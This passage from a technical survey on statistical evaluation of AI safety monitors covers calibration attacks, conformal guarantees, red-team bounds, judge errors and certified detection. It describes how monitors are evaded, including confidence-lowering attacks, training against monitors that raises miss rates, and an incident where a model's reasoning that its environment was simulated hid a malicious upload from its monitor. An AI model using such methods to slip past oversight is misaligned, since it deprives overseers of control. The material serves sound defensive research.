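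*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) builds a method around such random checks and mentions the monitoring of language models as an application. For each case, the method either outputs a set of plausible labels or requests the true label. It requests about 10,000 labels for a million cases. The method guarantees that the share of cases where it outputs a set containing the true label stays close to a chosen target. This guarantee assumes that the adversary fixed all the cases in advance, so it does not cover attackers who respond to the monitor. It also averages over all cases, so if 1% of cases are attacks, a monitor could be right 99% of the time and miss every attack.

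Measuring calibration precisely takes many labels even without an adversary. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) needed about ten million samples to certify a calibration error to within about 0.02. In the running example, the error after adaptation is 0.009, which is too small to detect at that precision.

### Experiments on calibration under attack

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) tested nine language models that classify prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Most were overconfident even on ordinary test data. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score (a combination of precision and TPR) of 92.8% but an expected calibration error of 34.9%. Nobody had designed these jailbreaks to affect WildGuard's probabilities, so an attacker who tried to might cause a larger calibration error.

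Other researchers have attacked a classifier's confidence without changing its decisions. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, made very small changes to photographs that lowered a classifier's confidence in the correct label. Its calibration error rose from 3.7% to 47.2%, while its accuracy stayed the same. For changes of the same size, the error of an adversarially trained version rose from 9.0% to at most 13.5%. Obadinma (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, reports similar attacks that need few queries, and finds that existing defences and recalibration methods still have significant limitations.

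Such attacks can defeat a safeguard that relies on confidence. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, studied a gate that accepts a model's answer to a question about an image only if the model's confidence is high enough. They altered the images slightly without changing a single character of the answers. A gate set to accept 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images then let through up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. In the worst-case test, the attacker knew which answers were wrong. This assumption is realistic for attacks on a monitor, because attackers usually know which of their own requests are harmful.

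Training a model to be calibrated on ordinary data does not keep it calibrated against an attacker. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that make quick decisions in a web browser and return a probability with each one. Two of the four were versions of Jev, which its developers had trained specifically for calibration. False claims planted on the page raised the average calibration error from 2.6% to about 36%. Accuracy also fell. One version of Jev went from 95% of decisions correct to 37%, while its average confidence fell only from 93% to 83%. Raising the confidence needed to act did not reliably screen out the errors, and sometimes increased the error rate among the remaining decisions.

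Calibration depended heavily on the type of attack. The newer version of Jev had a calibration error of 6.9% when the planted text gave a false answer, but 52.8% when the text misstated what the numbers on the page meant. An evaluation that planted only false answers would have suggested that this version's calibration was fairly robust.

### Certified calibration

Emde and colleagues also calculated limits on how far an attack can worsen calibration. Their method starts from a proven range for the model's confidence on each image. The range holds for all alterations up to a given size, and alterations within that size provably leave the label unchanged. The Brier score is worst when confidence is as low as possible on every correct answer and as high as possible on every wrong one. If the range is 0.7 to 0.95 for a correct answer and 0.4 to 0.8 for a wrong one, the worst score across the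 two is (0.3² + 0.8²)/2, or 0.365.

The worst calibration error is harder to find, because a change in confidence can move an image into a different group. Emde and colleagues search for it numerically, so their estimate could be too low. For small colour photographs, they estimated an error of about 10% under very small alterations. Under alterations 20 times as large, the estimate was 47%, even after training designed to reduce the error.

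Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, bound the error separately for each confidence group on medical images. Each bound is the sum of the measured error, an allowance for the limited sample and the most that the confidence could change under attack. They approximate the last term from the gradient at each image, so the bounds sometimes fail. The bounds held for 90% to 99% of the groups when the test images resembled the calibration images, and for fewer otherwise. The bounds were also loose. For the two smaller of their three main models, they differed from the actual error by 0.32 to 0.50 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

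All these limits apply to changes within a stated distance of an original image. They do not carry over to text monitors, because there is no agreed measure of distance between texts.

### What conformal prediction and risk control promise

An operator who cannot trust a monitor's probabilities can still use conformal prediction to guarantee a maximum false positive rate, with no assumptions about what the scores mean. Suppose the operator has the scores of 99 benign cases, and flags a new case only if at most four of them score as high or higher. If the new case is benign and comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of landing in the top five and being flagged.

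The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the new case could swap places with any calibration case without changing the probabilities. As *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes, the guarantee hardly depends on the scoring model. Even a monitor that assigned scores at random would satisfy it, though it would catch only about 5% of attacks. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), which applies the method to intrusion detection in industrial systems, states that it "does not prove attack separability".

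Schirmer and colleagues use a related method, risk control, to set alarm thresholds for language models. If k of n safe transcripts raise an alarm at a given threshold, that threshold is acceptable when

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the highest false alarm rate the operator will accept. Because the rule counts whole transcripts, it already allows for the many chances of a false alarm within each one. It limits the false alarm rate on average over possible calibration samples. A stricter version holds for a chosen share of samples, such as 95%, and so resembles the 59-case rule described earlier.

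In tests by Schirmer and colleagues, false alarms stayed within the limit on two collections of harmful conversations, but detection varied. A classifier trained on one of the collections caught nearly all of its harmful outputs, while Meta's general-purpose Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations in the other. They conclude that the quality of the underlying score limits how well a monitor performs, including when someone attacks it.

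The same formula can limit missed attacks if k is the number of misses among n labelled harmful cases. Schirmer and colleagues tested this version on mistakes in mathematics, which do not adapt to the monitor. In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) apply it to jailbreak conversations and guarantee that their system stops a chosen share of these conversations before the model gives an unsafe answer. They point out that stopping every conversation at the start would also satisfy the guarantee, so it does not limit the burden on ordinary users.

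Zhang and colleagues argue that exchangeability is a weaker assumption than it sounds. If a developer hires attackers at random from a pool and future attackers come from the same pool, the two groups' conversations are exchangeable, even though each attacker adapts from one message to the next. This is reasonable for a single conversation, but an attacker can start another after the system stops the first, having learned something that the attackers in the calibration data did not know. Real attackers are also not a random sample of the people a developer would hire.

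In the running example, a threshold of 1.36 catches 95% of known attacks at an FPR of about 9%. Against adapted attacks with a mean score of 1, it catches 36%. The calculation behind the guarantee is still correct, but the attacks no longer come from the assumed distribution. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports an attack of this kind that exploits language models' tendency to go along with others. A standard correction for shifted data gives more weight to calibration cases whose inputs have become more common. It does not help against this attack, because the attack leaves the questions unchanged.

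Operators can instead calibrate on attacks that try to evade the monitor. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, study this approach in image classifiers that output a set of possible labels. The stronger the attack during calibration, the more often the set contains the correct label. Operators cannot hit a target rate exactly without knowing how strong the real attack will be, but the rate can stay near the target over a range of attack strengths, for example between 87% and 93% for a target of 90%. Calibrating on stronger attacks shifts this range of strengths upwards without widening it.

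An operator prepares a monitor for stronger attacks by lowering its threshold. To catch 95% of the adapted attacks in the running example, the operator would need a threshold of about −0.64, which would also flag 74% of benign cases.

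## In what sense is a measured curve a bound?

Evaluators can test a monitor against only some of the attacks it might face, so the results give an upper bound on its worst-case performance but not a lower bound.

Let A be the set of attack policies that the real adversary could use, and let TPR_π(α) be the monitor's true positive rate against policy π at an FPR of α. The worst-case detection rate is

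W(α) = the minimum of TPR_π(α) over all policies π in A.

The minimum of a set of numbers cannot exceed any of them, so for every tested policy π that belongs to A,

W(α) ≤ TPR_π(α).

Apart from sampling error, a measured TPR is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case detection rate, provided that the real adversary can use the tested attacks. In the running example, tests on known attacks show that the worst-case rate at an FPR of 1% is at most 75%, and tests on the adapted attacks with mean 1 lower this bound to 9.2%. A weak red team still gives a valid bound, but the bound can be far too high. Here, the 75% bound exceeds the worst-case rate by at least 65.8 percentage points.

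Researchers treat the robust accuracy of image classifiers the same way. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that computing it exactly is generally intractable, so evaluators attack each image to get an upper bound, and stronger attacks tighten that bound.

A measured TPR of 75% is an upper bound on W, so it does not show that the monitor catches at least 75% of attacks. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" in their 2019 guide, because a defence is effective only if no attack can get past it. A lower bound on W needs a mathematical proof, which is possible only for some monitors.

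The upper bound also applies only to the worst case. If most attackers are unskilled and keep using known methods, the monitor may still catch about 75% of attacks, even though a better attacker could force the rate down to 9.2%.

### Combining several attack policies

With several tested policies, the best available bound at each FPR is the lowest of the measured TPRs. Plotted against the FPR, these minimum values form the lower envelope of the ROC curves:

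E(α) = the minimum of TPR₁(α), TPR₂(α), …, TPR_k(α).

The table shows the envelope for three attack policies from the running example.

| Attack scores | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 16% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, mean 3 | 75% | 91% | 98% |
| Adapted attacks, mean 1 | 9.2% | 26% | 50% |
| Always 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Lower envelope | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Different policies set the envelope at different FPRs, so the area under it (0.71) is less than the AUROC against any single policy (the lowest is 0.76). An attacker would have to know roughly where the operator had set the threshold to hold the monitor to the envelope at every FPR.

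A report should give the envelope at the FPRs the operator might use. For each value, it should name the policy that produced it and state the number of attacks and the effort behind it. It should also include the individual curves, because an envelope that comes from one policy out of ten may change a lot if that policy turns out to be infeasible.

As with the minimum over attack types, sampling error tends to make the envelope too low. Besides re-testing the worst policy on new attacks, evaluators can calculate an upper confidence limit for each of the k policies at the 1 − 0.05/k level (99.75% for 20 policies). The lowest of these limits is an upper bound on the worst-case rate with at least 95% confidence.

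*MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) evaluates detectors using the worst result on each image, a method the 2019 guide also recommends. A detector gets credit for an image only if it flags every attack that fools the classifier. Suppose a monitor faces three attack policies on the same 100 goals and misses ten goals under each policy, with no overlap. The lower envelope is 90%, but the detection rate under *MEAD*'s measure is 70%.

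The 70% is the right figure for an attacker who knows which policy works for each goal, or who can try all three without consequences. But if the monitor makes random errors, this measure falls with every policy added, even if the new policies are no better than the old ones. The envelope can instead hide poor performance on particular goals, because it averages over them. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90% doesn't show how badly the classifier does on the images that are easiest to attack.

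### Zero misses in 300 attacks

Suppose that a red team runs 300 independent attacks under one policy and the monitor flags them all. The measured miss rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. For n attacks without a miss, the calculation used earlier for false alarms gives a 95% upper limit of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. For 300 attacks, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.99% on the miss rate at 95% confidence. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n, or 1% here.

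The 95% means that if many red teams ran such tests and calculated an upper limit each time, at most 5% of the limits would fall below the true rate. A two-sided 95% interval splits the 5% between its two ends, so for the same data its upper end is 1.22%. Reports should state whether they use a one-sided limit or a two-sided interval.

The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the method to any number of misses. With k misses in n attacks, its one-sided upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer misses would have a 5% chance:

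Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, with i running from 0 to k.

One miss in 300 attacks raises the limit to 1.6%, and three misses raise it to 2.6%.

Many evaluators use a normal approximation instead, which calculates the width of the interval from the measured rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that this interval has zero width when the measured rate is zero, as if the evaluator were certain. In their simulations with 100 questions per test, these nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from resampling the data also contained it less than 95% of the time.

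Bowyer and colleagues find the Clopper-Pearson interval wider than necessary and prefer either the Wilson interval, which is an approximation, or a Bayesian one. For zero misses in 300 attacks, the one-sided 95% Wilson limit is 0.89%. But a monitor with a true miss rate of 0.95% has a 5.7% chance of passing such a test without a miss, which is more than the 5% that a 95% limit should allow, so the Wilson limit is slightly too low in this case. When the purpose is to approve a monitor, the Clopper-Pearson interval is worth its extra width because its guarantee holds at every miss rate.

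All these limits assume independent attacks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that benchmark prompts often come from a modest number of templates, so their results tend to go together. If each template produces m prompts and the correlation within a template is ρ, a standard approximation for the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 30 templates, ten attacks per template and a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes within a template, the 300 attacks provide about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.99% to about 1.9%. If all ten attacks from a template always had the same outcome, there would be only 30 independent results and the limit would be 9.5%. Kaur treats the effective sample size as a rough guide and recommends using a statistical model of the clusters to calculate the final interval.

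The problem is worse for adaptive attacks. If a red-teamer makes a hundred attempts, basing each on the last, the whole campaign counts as one trial. A second trial would have to use a different person or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. A single failed campaign rules out very little, because the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that such a campaign succeeds is still 95%.

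### Attacks that nobody tried

More data reduces sampling error for the policy under test, but no sample size bounds the miss rate for a different policy. In the running example, testing on a million known attacks would estimate the 75% TPR to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but would provide no information about the TPR on the adapted attacks.

Kaur gives a short argument that a clean test cannot rule out failure in deployment without an assumption that links the test inputs to the real ones. Suppose all the failures lie in one region of possible inputs, and the test almost never draws from that region while real use almost always does. Then a clean test and a failure in deployment are both very likely.

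The *policy* often depends on who does the testing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the make-up of a red team, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can significantly change the outcome. A confidence interval from one team's attacks does not include this variation.

In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) kept a monitor and its test tasks fixed, varied the attack policy, and measured miss rates from under 1% to 23%. They conclude that treating a miss rate as evidence about deployment needs a separate justification.

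Evaluators want to know the chance that a monitor fails to flag an AI agent's first dangerous action after deployment. They have no examples of that action yet, so they use test attacks in its place. The deployed agent might never behave as it does in those attacks. The test environment may also differ from the real one, and the harmful goals chosen for the tests may differ from what a dangerous agent would pursue. Griffin and colleagues use the term "legitimacy argument" for an explicit case that the test attacks are informative despite these differences.

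Anyone who believes that the true miss rate is close to the bottom of the measured range has to explain why the more successful attacks should count for less. An evaluator whose attacks all give similar rates has to argue instead that no untried attack policy would have given a much higher one. Griffin and colleagues made little progress for several weeks before they found three distinct ways past the monitor. If they had stopped early, they would have reported a narrow range of low miss rates.

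A common argument for trusting a measured miss rate is that the test was harder than deployment will be, so the true rate should be lower. Griffin and colleagues see a dilemma in this argument. If evaluators give the attacker many advantages, they may find a high miss rate that developers can dismiss as unrealistic. If they give the attacker fewer advantages, they can't easily show that the test was harder than deployment.

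A claim about the worst case requires only that the tested attacks are available to the adversary, not that they are typical. It is easier to establish that an attack is available to a human attacker, who can send any input the system accepts, than to an agent whose own behaviour is the threat. Such an agent may never produce a particular record of harmful actions, even if it could in principle.

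### What can make the bound false

The bound fails if the evaluators use attacks that are impossible in deployment, because the measured TPR can then be lower than any a real adversary could force. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers who attack a defence to stay within the threat model it claims to cover. Attacks outside that model can produce useful findings, but they do not refute the original claim.

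An attack counts if the adversary could carry it out, even if they could not have discovered it themselves. Suppose evaluators find an input using the monitor's numerical scores, which users never see. An outsider would find the same input harder to discover, but could still send it after learning of it from someone else. Evaluators should therefore say whether A contains every input an adversary could send, or only the policies that an adversary with a given level of access could develop.

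Tests can also leave traces in the attacks. In some of the transcripts Griffin and colleagues describe, the agent mentions a "side task" that appears nowhere in the instructions shown to the monitor. Monitors often quote the phrase when they flag these transcripts. Such giveaways raise the measured TPR, so the upper bound still holds but is looser. They are much more misleading if someone reads the TPR as an estimate of how the monitor will perform in deployment.

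Other traces help the attack. In some cases that the monitor did not flag, its explanation was that the agent had imagined an instruction and made an honest mistake. If real agents do not make this kind of mistake, the measured TPR may be too low and the bound may be false.

Real incidents can also have features that mislead a monitor. Griffin and colleagues cite a security test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic later ran its monitor on the record, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, compared with about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Griffin and colleagues know of no published attack policy that had produced this form of reasoning.

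Selecting attacks after seeing the results can also make the bound false. Suppose a monitor's verdicts are random, and it catches each attack with 75% probability. If an evaluator runs 1,000 attacks and keeps only the roughly 250 that the monitor missed, the measured TPR on those attacks is zero, but the monitor would catch about 75% of them on a second run. If the monitor is deterministic, however, the selected attacks will get through again, and an attacker can reuse them. An evaluator can tell the two cases apart by re-testing the selected attacks.

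The measured miss rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Evaluators often calculate it only over attacks that achieve their goal. Griffin and colleagues point out that a red team could then raise the miss rate by deliberately failing whenever it expected the monitor to flag an attack. When they also counted flagged failures against the attacker, the higher of their miss rates fell by about a sixth. The effect was small in this test, but a red team with a stronger incentive could make it larger. Kaur recommends fixing the sampling method and decision criteria in advance, which removes much of this freedom.

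### Errors in judging whether an attack worked

In large tests, a language model usually judges whether each attack achieved its harmful goal. When this judge counts a harmless output as a success and the monitor rightly leaves it unflagged, the evaluator wrongly records a miss. Suppose a monitor flags 36 of 40 harmful outputs, a TPR of 90%. If the judge also labels 20 harmless outputs as harmful and the monitor flags two of them, the measured TPR is 38/60, or 63%. A judge that overlooks successful attacks leaves them out of the count, which may hide a weakness.

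*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audits four automated judges using 6,642 human-checked samples. The outputs came from four open language models under five methods of attack, one of which was to ask directly for harmful help. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. Changing the threshold did not help much. One judge's AUROC on outputs from a single model ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. Judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously, so taking a vote among several does not reliably correct their errors.

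These errors can reverse a comparison between attacks. In one case, the attack method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after the researchers corrected for false successes. The method generates many outputs and counts as successful if the judge labels any one of them harmful, so each output is another chance for a false success.

The audit probably understates the judges' accuracy on a complete set of attack outputs. People checked only outputs that another automated judge had already labelled harmful, so the sample leaves out most plain refusals, which are presumably easier to classify. For the same reason, the audit can't show how many real successes that judge missed. The human labels record whether the model tried to comply, not whether its instructions would work, so even a judge that matched them perfectly could count useless instructions as a successful attack.

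Evaluators can correct for a judge's errors if they know how often it makes them. Let h be the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Then

judged success rate = f + (h − f) × true success rate.

Suppose that 1% of attacks succeed, h is 90% and f is 5%. The judge then labels 5.85% of attacks as successes, and 85% of those labels are wrong. This share grows as the system under test improves, because fewer attacks really succeed.

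*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate h and f from human-labelled outputs, solve the equation for the true rate and give a confidence interval. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same equation to adjust the limit instead. In this example, an evaluator who wants a true success rate of at most 1% would compare the judged rate with 5.85%. Both methods require labelled outputs that resemble the ones under test, because accuracy varied with the combination of attack and model in the audit. Both also fail when the judge is close to guessing, because h and f are then nearly equal and the judged rate hardly depends on the true one.

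### When a measurement expires

A measured TPR is specific to one monitor, threshold and attack policy. If developers use the monitor's score in training the guarded model, they change the model and the distribution of its harmful outputs. The earlier TPR is then no longer an estimate of the monitor's TPR on the new model.

Griffin and colleagues report a measured miss rate of under 1% before training and about 21% afterwards, although the training used only the verdicts of other, stand-in monitors. A developer therefore can't assume that a monitor's results remain valid just because training never used that monitor's score.

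The size of this change may not carry over to ordinary training. Griffin and colleagues were trying to make the monitor fail, while a developer usually trains a model to be useful and penalises flagged behaviour. In a second test environment, the same trained model still had a miss rate below 1%. But a measurement can become outdated even without a deliberate attack. In the experiments by Wong and colleagues, described earlier, a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would suppress cheating during training.

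If a developer trains several versions of a model and releases the one the monitor flags least, that choice also favours low scores. A report should therefore name the versions of the model and monitor, and state whether anyone used the monitor's scores to train or select the model.

The upper bound stays valid longer than the estimate. If attackers discover new methods while the old ones still work, A grows and the minimum TPR over it cannot rise, so the old bound still holds. The bound may fail if retraining stops some of the old attacks from working, because the attack that produced the lowest TPR may no longer be available. A change to the monitor or its threshold requires a new measurement.

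### Can a one-sided bound support an approval?

Someone deciding whether to approve a monitor wants to know that it will catch at least a certain share of attacks. Even a tight upper bound cannot establish this. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) similarly argues that failing to elicit a dangerous capability from a model is weak evidence that the model lacks it, since there is no principled way to tell whether the testers tried everything. A red team may likewise fail to get attacks past a monitor because of its own limits.

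An upper bound can still justify rejecting a monitor. Suppose the operator requires a TPR of at least 90% at an FPR of 1%, and at that FPR the monitor catches 240 of 300 independent attacks under a policy available to real adversaries. The 95% upper confidence limit on its TPR is about 84%, so the monitor fails the requirement however well it does on other attacks.

An approver can also reject a monitor that nobody has broken. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a claim of robustness to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. A mathematician can reject a proof for one wrong step without showing that the theorem is false. By this standard, a developer who tested only weak attacks has not made the case for approval, and the approver does not have to find a stronger attack.

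The bounds can also help rank monitors if each has faced the same attack effort at the same FPR. If red teams with equal time and access reduce one monitor's TPR to 60% and another's to 20%, the first has resisted that amount of effort better. This does not prove that the first monitor's worst-case TPR is higher, because an untried attack might reduce it to 10%. But an operator who expects attackers with similar resources has good reason to prefer the first monitor.

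Equal effort is hard to arrange, since the same method may suit one monitor's design better than another's. Kaur cites work by Chouldechova and colleagues, who found that attack success rates rarely meet the conditions for a valid comparison between systems. Detecting small differences also requires large samples. An evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per system for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%.

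Kaur also disagrees that a failed attack tells an approver nothing. Applied to monitors, the argument starts from the chance that a red-team campaign breaks a weak monitor, q₁, and the chance that it breaks a strong one, q₀. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the monitor is weak by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one failed campaign divides those odds by nine. An approver who thought the monitor was equally likely to be weak or strong would now put the probability that it is weak at 10%. If q₀ is 85%, the probability falls only to 40%, because the campaign usually breaks strong monitors too.

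To estimate q₁, evaluators can run the campaign on monitors known to be weak, much as Zimmermann and colleagues test attacks on classifiers with a planted weakness. Few developers report this estimate, and it applies only to weaknesses like those in the known weak monitors. If the campaign could not find some other kind of weakness, its failure to find one is no evidence that the monitor lacks it.

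## Which worst-case guarantees can be proved?

A proof can put a floor under the detection rate for every attack in a stated set, including attacks that nobody has tried. Red-teaming supplies only a ceiling. If L(α) is the proved floor at an FPR of α, and a red team measures TPR_π(α) with an attack policy π from the same set, the worst-case detection rate lies between the two:

L(α) ≤ W(α) ≤ TPR_π(α).

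Suppose someone proves that attackers in the running example can lower the score of a known attack by at most 0.5. At the threshold of 2.33, the monitor still catches every attack that originally scored 2.83 or more, so its TPR is at least 57%. If a red team finds a way to lower every score by 0.4, the measured TPR is 61%. The worst-case TPR must then lie between 57% and 61%, so more red-teaming can lower the upper bound by at most four points. The 57% guarantee does not cover the adapted attacks with mean 1, because they lower scores by more than 0.5.

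### Huber's robust tests

A monitor that scores many actions can combine the evidence by multiplying their likelihood ratios. In the running example, an action with score s has a ratio of e^(3s − 4.5), which is about 90 when s is 3. Nine such actions would normally be conclusive, but a single action with a score of −12 cancels all nine. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests* (2024) describes this weakness of the classical test.

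Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, solved the problem by assuming that each distribution is only approximately known. In one version, a share η of the observations can come from anywhere:

true distribution = (1 − η) × assumed distribution + η × any distribution.

Huber looked for the benign and harmful distributions that are hardest to tell apart under this assumption, which statisticians call the least favourable pair. The corrupted benign cases look as much like attacks as possible, and the corrupted attacks look as benign as possible. A test built for this pair makes no more errors on any other permitted pair, so its error rates on the least favourable pair are upper bounds on its error rates for all permitted pairs.

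The best test is the ordinary likelihood ratio test with a limit on how much any one observation can count. Ratios below a lower limit c′ count as c′, and ratios above an upper limit c″ count as c″. With η at 1% in the running example, the limits are about 1/46 and 46. Each of the nine suspicious actions counts as 46, and the action that scored −12 counts as 1/46. The combined ratio is 46⁸, which is still overwhelming evidence of an attack. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that the same limited test stays optimal for any number of observations.

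Huber's assumption, that at most a fraction η of attacks come from people who can adapt, gives a lower bound on the share of attacks caught by a monitor that makes one decision per case. If η is 10% and the monitor catches 75% of the other attacks, it catches at least 90% × 75%, or 67.5%, of all attacks, whatever the people who can adapt do. Calculating this bound doesn't require knowing how the monitor works. But successful methods spread, and if every attacker copies the best one, η is 100% and the bound is zero.

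Several other conditions limit the theory. The limits c′ and c″ depend on η, as *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) points out, and a monitor's operator rarely knows η. In the running example, if η reaches 46% on both sides, the same distribution could be either benign or harmful, and no test can guarantee anything. Huber also treated the two assumed distributions as known exactly. When only samples are available, the likelihood ratio is infinite for any value that appears only among the attacks and zero for any value that appears only among the benign cases. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2021) shows that Huber's construction then gives no meaningful test. Some robust testing problems also have no least favourable pair.

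An attacker can also choose each action based on the previous ones. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) describes later tests that remain valid when the corruption of each observation depends on what came before, as long as the amount of corruption stays within a stated limit.

### Guaranteed AUROC for image detectors

Proofs about neural networks usually assume a limit on how far the attacker can alter each input, rather than on how many inputs the attacker controls. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) studied detectors that flag images unlike those a classifier was built for. These detectors treat low classifier confidence as a sign that an image is foreign. In the paper's main colour-photograph test, the attacker could change each colour value of a foreign image by up to 0.01, on a scale from 0 to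 1, to raise the classifier's confidence. The familiar images were left unaltered, like the benign cases in a monitor's test.

The researchers calculated an upper bound on the confidence with interval bound propagation. This method starts from the range of values each pixel can take and computes, layer by layer, a range for every number inside the network. If one unit computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Because a and b depend on the same pixels, they may never jointly take the values needed to reach either extreme. The ranges can therefore be too wide but never too narrow, so the upper bound holds for every permitted alteration.

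Bitterwolf and colleagues reported three AUROCs for each detector. They measured one on unaltered images and one under attack, and calculated the guaranteed AUROC from the ceilings on confidence. The worst-case AUROC lies between the guaranteed figure and the figure under attack. These are their results for CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and CIFAR-100 as the foreign ones:

| Training method | Unaltered | Under attack | Guaranteed |
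|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| ACET | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% |
| GOOD, 80% of foreign images | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD, all foreign images | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

Outlier Exposure trains the classifier to have low confidence on foreign images, and ACET does the same with attacked versions of those images. GOOD, the paper's own method, trains the classifier to keep the proved upper bound on its confidence low, either for the easiest 80% of the foreign training images or for all of them.

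A guaranteed AUROC of 0% means that the method could prove nothing, not that an attack can push the AUROC to zero. ACET may be better than GOOD in the worst case, but its 74.5% was measured under particular attacks, and a stronger one might lower it. Bitterwolf and colleagues warned that their attacks might have overestimated some detectors. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) later retrained ACET and measured an AUROC of 4.0% under attack on the same pair of datasets. They had also changed the network and the training images, and found that ACET's training gave inconsistent results, so a stronger attack explains at most part of the fall. For the GOOD detectors in the table, no attack within the permitted size could push the AUROC below the guaranteed figure.

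Those guarantees are weak, though. Random scores have an AUROC of 50% whatever the attacker does, so a guarantee of 42.3% is worse than random and 54.2% is only slightly better. GOOD did much better on an easier task, with photographs of house numbers as the familiar images and CIFAR-100 as the foreign ones. Its guaranteed AUROC there was 97.3%, even though the attacker could change each value by up to 0.03.

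Meinke and colleagues reduced the loss in ordinary performance by combining two networks. A small network with proved bounds estimates the probability q that an image is familiar, while a large one without such bounds classifies the object. The combined confidence in any answer is q times the large network's confidence in it plus (1 − q)/K, where K is the number of possible answers. Even if an attacker makes the large network completely confident, the combined confidence cannot exceed q + (1 − q)/K. With ten possible answers and a proved limit of 0.3 on q, the combined confidence is at most 0.37.

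With house numbers as the foreign images and CIFAR-10 as the familiar ones, this detector had an AUROC of 98.3% on unaltered images and 54.1% under attack, with a guaranteed minimum of 53.3%. Across all the datasets tested, the AUROC under attack was at most 1.4 points above the guaranteed minimum. Stronger attacks could therefore lower it only slightly, but the detector does little better than chance in the worst case.

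In these worst-case AUROCs, the attacker can alter each foreign image but cannot swap it for another. Meinke and colleagues considered using only the worst foreign image instead, but rejected the idea because a single image with high confidence would bring the AUROC close to zero. Their choice suits attackers with fixed goals, but not an attacker who can use any of the images.

A guaranteed AUROC is also a poor guide to detection at a useful threshold. Meinke and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar images, which corresponds to a 5% FPR for a monitor. At that threshold, no existing method, including theirs, could guarantee a meaningful detection rate.

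Later researchers extended the proofs to other detectors with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and averages the detector's results. A small alteration to the input can change this average only slightly. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) added a step that removes the noise, so that standard detectors could have guarantees too. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) reports a guaranteed AUROC of 98.2% on one set of product images, for alterations with a Euclidean size of up to 0.2. Guarantees against larger alterations require more noise, which eventually hides the defects the detector is meant to find.

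### Differential privacy and its audits

In membership inference, discussed earlier, the attacker draws the ROC curve and the defender wants it to be low. A proof therefore gives a ceiling on the attacker's TPR, and a successful attack gives a floor under the amount of leakage. Differential privacy supplies the proof. A training method has this property if adding or removing any one record hardly changes the probability of any outcome. For every set S of possible outcomes,

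P(outcome in S with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome in S without it) + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. If S contains the outcomes that lead an attacker to say the record was in the training data, the first probability is the TPR and the second is the FPR. Therefore

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

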